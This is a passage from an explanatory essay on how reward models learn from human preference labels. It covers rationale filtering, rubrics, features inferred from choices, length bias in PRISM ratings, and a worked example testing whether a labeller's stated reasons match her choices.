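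*RationalRewards* (2026), a project on AI-made images, adds a test of whether each rationale predicts its label. A large model writes the rationales to fit known labels, and the developers keep only those that pass, about 72%. The resulting reward model needed 10 to 20 times less data than competing models. The paper attributes this to information already in the large model, not to anything new from the labellers. The test can't detect a plausible but false explanation. If a labeller picked an image for its bright colours and the rationale praises its accurate shadows, the rationale still passes because it predicts the right image.

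A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a reply. Developers can train a model to predict the scores people give on each criterion. They can also show people the criteria before they choose between replies, and train the model only on the choices, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved a reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when people also saw guidelines and a list of desirable attributes, tailored to the task, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and strong language models.

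Each method used a different set of examples, and before the experiment, reward models trained on those sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so differences between the examples could account for most of the criteria's 0.7-point advantage. The larger gain is more convincing, but it probably came both from helping people find out facts and from telling them what to look for. Rating every attribute made students' course choices worse by the experts' standard, so a project that adopts a rubric should compare its labels with those from people who simply choose.

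### Inferring criteria from the labels

Developers can also leave labellers' reasons aside and infer their criteria from what they chose. Fitted weights do this for a list of attributes that an analyst has drawn up. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the attributes too:

1. It converts each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracts one reply's numbers from the other's. A small neural network learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair.
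2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a few words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against new pairs.
3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning when length stays the same.

These features predicted labels with an average score of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a full reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They revealed some criteria that a developer would not have written into the instructions.

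| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 points |
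| Community Alignment | Emphasises the environment | −34 points |

The replies people choose between limit what researchers can infer about their preferences. If every reply in a dataset is equally polite, for example, its labels can't show how much people care about politeness. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about their values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mostly in style and in willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to express diverse values and differed more in content.

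The inferred criteria can also be misleading when labellers don't explain their choices. Three quarters of the labellers in Community Alignment placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the −34 points. In the examples, Movva and colleagues found replies that raised sustainability when nobody had asked about it, such as in advice on building a first website. A short comment such as "I asked about websites" would have prevented the misunderstanding. A reward model that learns only from the labels might score environmental advice lower even when someone wants it.

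Some labellers in Community Alignment wrote explanations, which the method did not use. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, a language model judged that 60.4% mentioned at least one of the four features that distinguished the replies, compared with 33.3% for four features that did not. This shows that people often mention real differences between the replies, but those differences may not have influenced their choices. A feature could count as mentioned whether or not it predicted the choice, and even if the labeller's opinion of it was the opposite of what the feature described.

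Developers can act on inferred criteria by changing the labels. In Chatbot Arena, people usually preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. When Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of these labels, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities did not suffer. This may be the right decision, but the voters may well have meant their choices, so reversing the labels replaces their preference with the developer's judgement of what a chatbot should do rather than correcting a mistake.

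### "More accurate", when the labels follow length

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with how they scored 29,347 replies. Of the 12 text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with the scores. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100 when the other features were the same. The survey had asked participants about factual accuracy and six other qualities, but not about length.

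Participants also tended to see longer replies as more factual. The researchers used the density of numbers and names in a reply to estimate its factual content, and this was almost unrelated to how factual the reply seemed. The measure is crude, so the longer replies may really have been more accurate. When participants said how much a quality had influenced their choice, their answers closely matched how good the reply had seemed on that quality and were hardly related to the reply's length. Someone who says a reply was more accurate may therefore be truthfully reporting how it seemed, even if its length contributed to that impression. Similarly, the students who watched a cold teacher in the 1977 experiments really did find his accent irritating.

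Suppose a labeller compares 100 pairs of letters written to a landlord. In 80 pairs the longer letter is also the more accurate one, and in the other 20 the shorter letter is. She picks the longer letter 90% of the time in both groups, so accuracy has no effect on her choices, but she always gives "more accurate" as her reason. That is never why she chose the letter, but the letter she chose is in fact the more accurate one in 72 of the first 80 pairs and 2 of the other 20, or 74% of the time.

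What a system learns from her depends on whether it has its own way of checking accuracy, such as looking up the notice period.

| The system learns from | What it does when the longer letter is less accurate |
|---|---|
| Her labels alone | Prefers the longer letter |
| Her reasons alone, and checks accuracy itself | Prefers the shorter letter |
| Her reasons alone, and learns what "accurate" means from the letters she calls accurate | Prefers the longer letter and calls it accurate |
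| Both, and checks accuracy itself | Finds that her label and her reason conflict |
| Both, without checking | Prefers the longer letter and calls it accurate |

Adding her reasons without checking them can make matters worse, because the system then describes a preference for length as a preference for accuracy. A check finds 26 false reasons, 18 of them involving a longer letter, but these don't show whether she would rather have the long letter or the accurate one. To find out, a developer could show her some of those 18 cases, point out the wrong notice period, and ask whether she stands by her choice.

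If the data contained only the first 80 pairs, we could not tell from the labels how much length and accuracy each affect her choices. In these pairs, one letter is both longer and more accurate, and she picks it 90% of the time, a gap of 2.2 in the Bradley–Terry formula. That gap could come from length alone, accuracy alone, or any mixture of the two. Her stated reason would then have the most influence on what the system learns, and we could not use her choices to test it.

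The problem would show up if she compared ten pairs of letters of equal length, with one letter in each pair giving the correct notice period and the other a wrong one. If accuracy plays no part in her choices, she will pick the correct letter about five times. If accuracy influences her as much as length seemed to, she will pick it about nine times. Guessing would produce nine or more correct picks only 1% of the time.

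Nine out of ten would not prove that accuracy drove her earlier choices, since she may look at the facts only when the letters are similar in length. The developer should therefore add pairs of letters that contain the same facts, with one letter padded. If she keeps choosing the padded letter and calling it more accurate, her reason neither explains nor justifies her choices.

The same approach works on a reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model suggest reasons why a reward model preferred a reply. These include real improvements, such as better reasoning, and shortcuts, such as unnecessary length. Each reason must be something a small edit could add or remove, so a developer can make the edit and score the reply again. This is harder with a person, who may remember the first version.

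People's comments about length can show how much it matters to them. In the PRISM data, participants who had asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight in other conversations, including later ones. Participants' priorities among the seven qualities in the survey did not predict how much weight they gave length. Chen and colleagues found that adding the comments about length and formatting improved their accuracy in predicting which replies a person would prefer by 0.13 percentage points, while adding the person's reasons for earlier choices didn't improve it. The gain is tiny, partly because few people brought the subject up. The researchers' search, which missed many indirect requests, found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. To learn what the others prefer, a developer will have to ask them about length directly.
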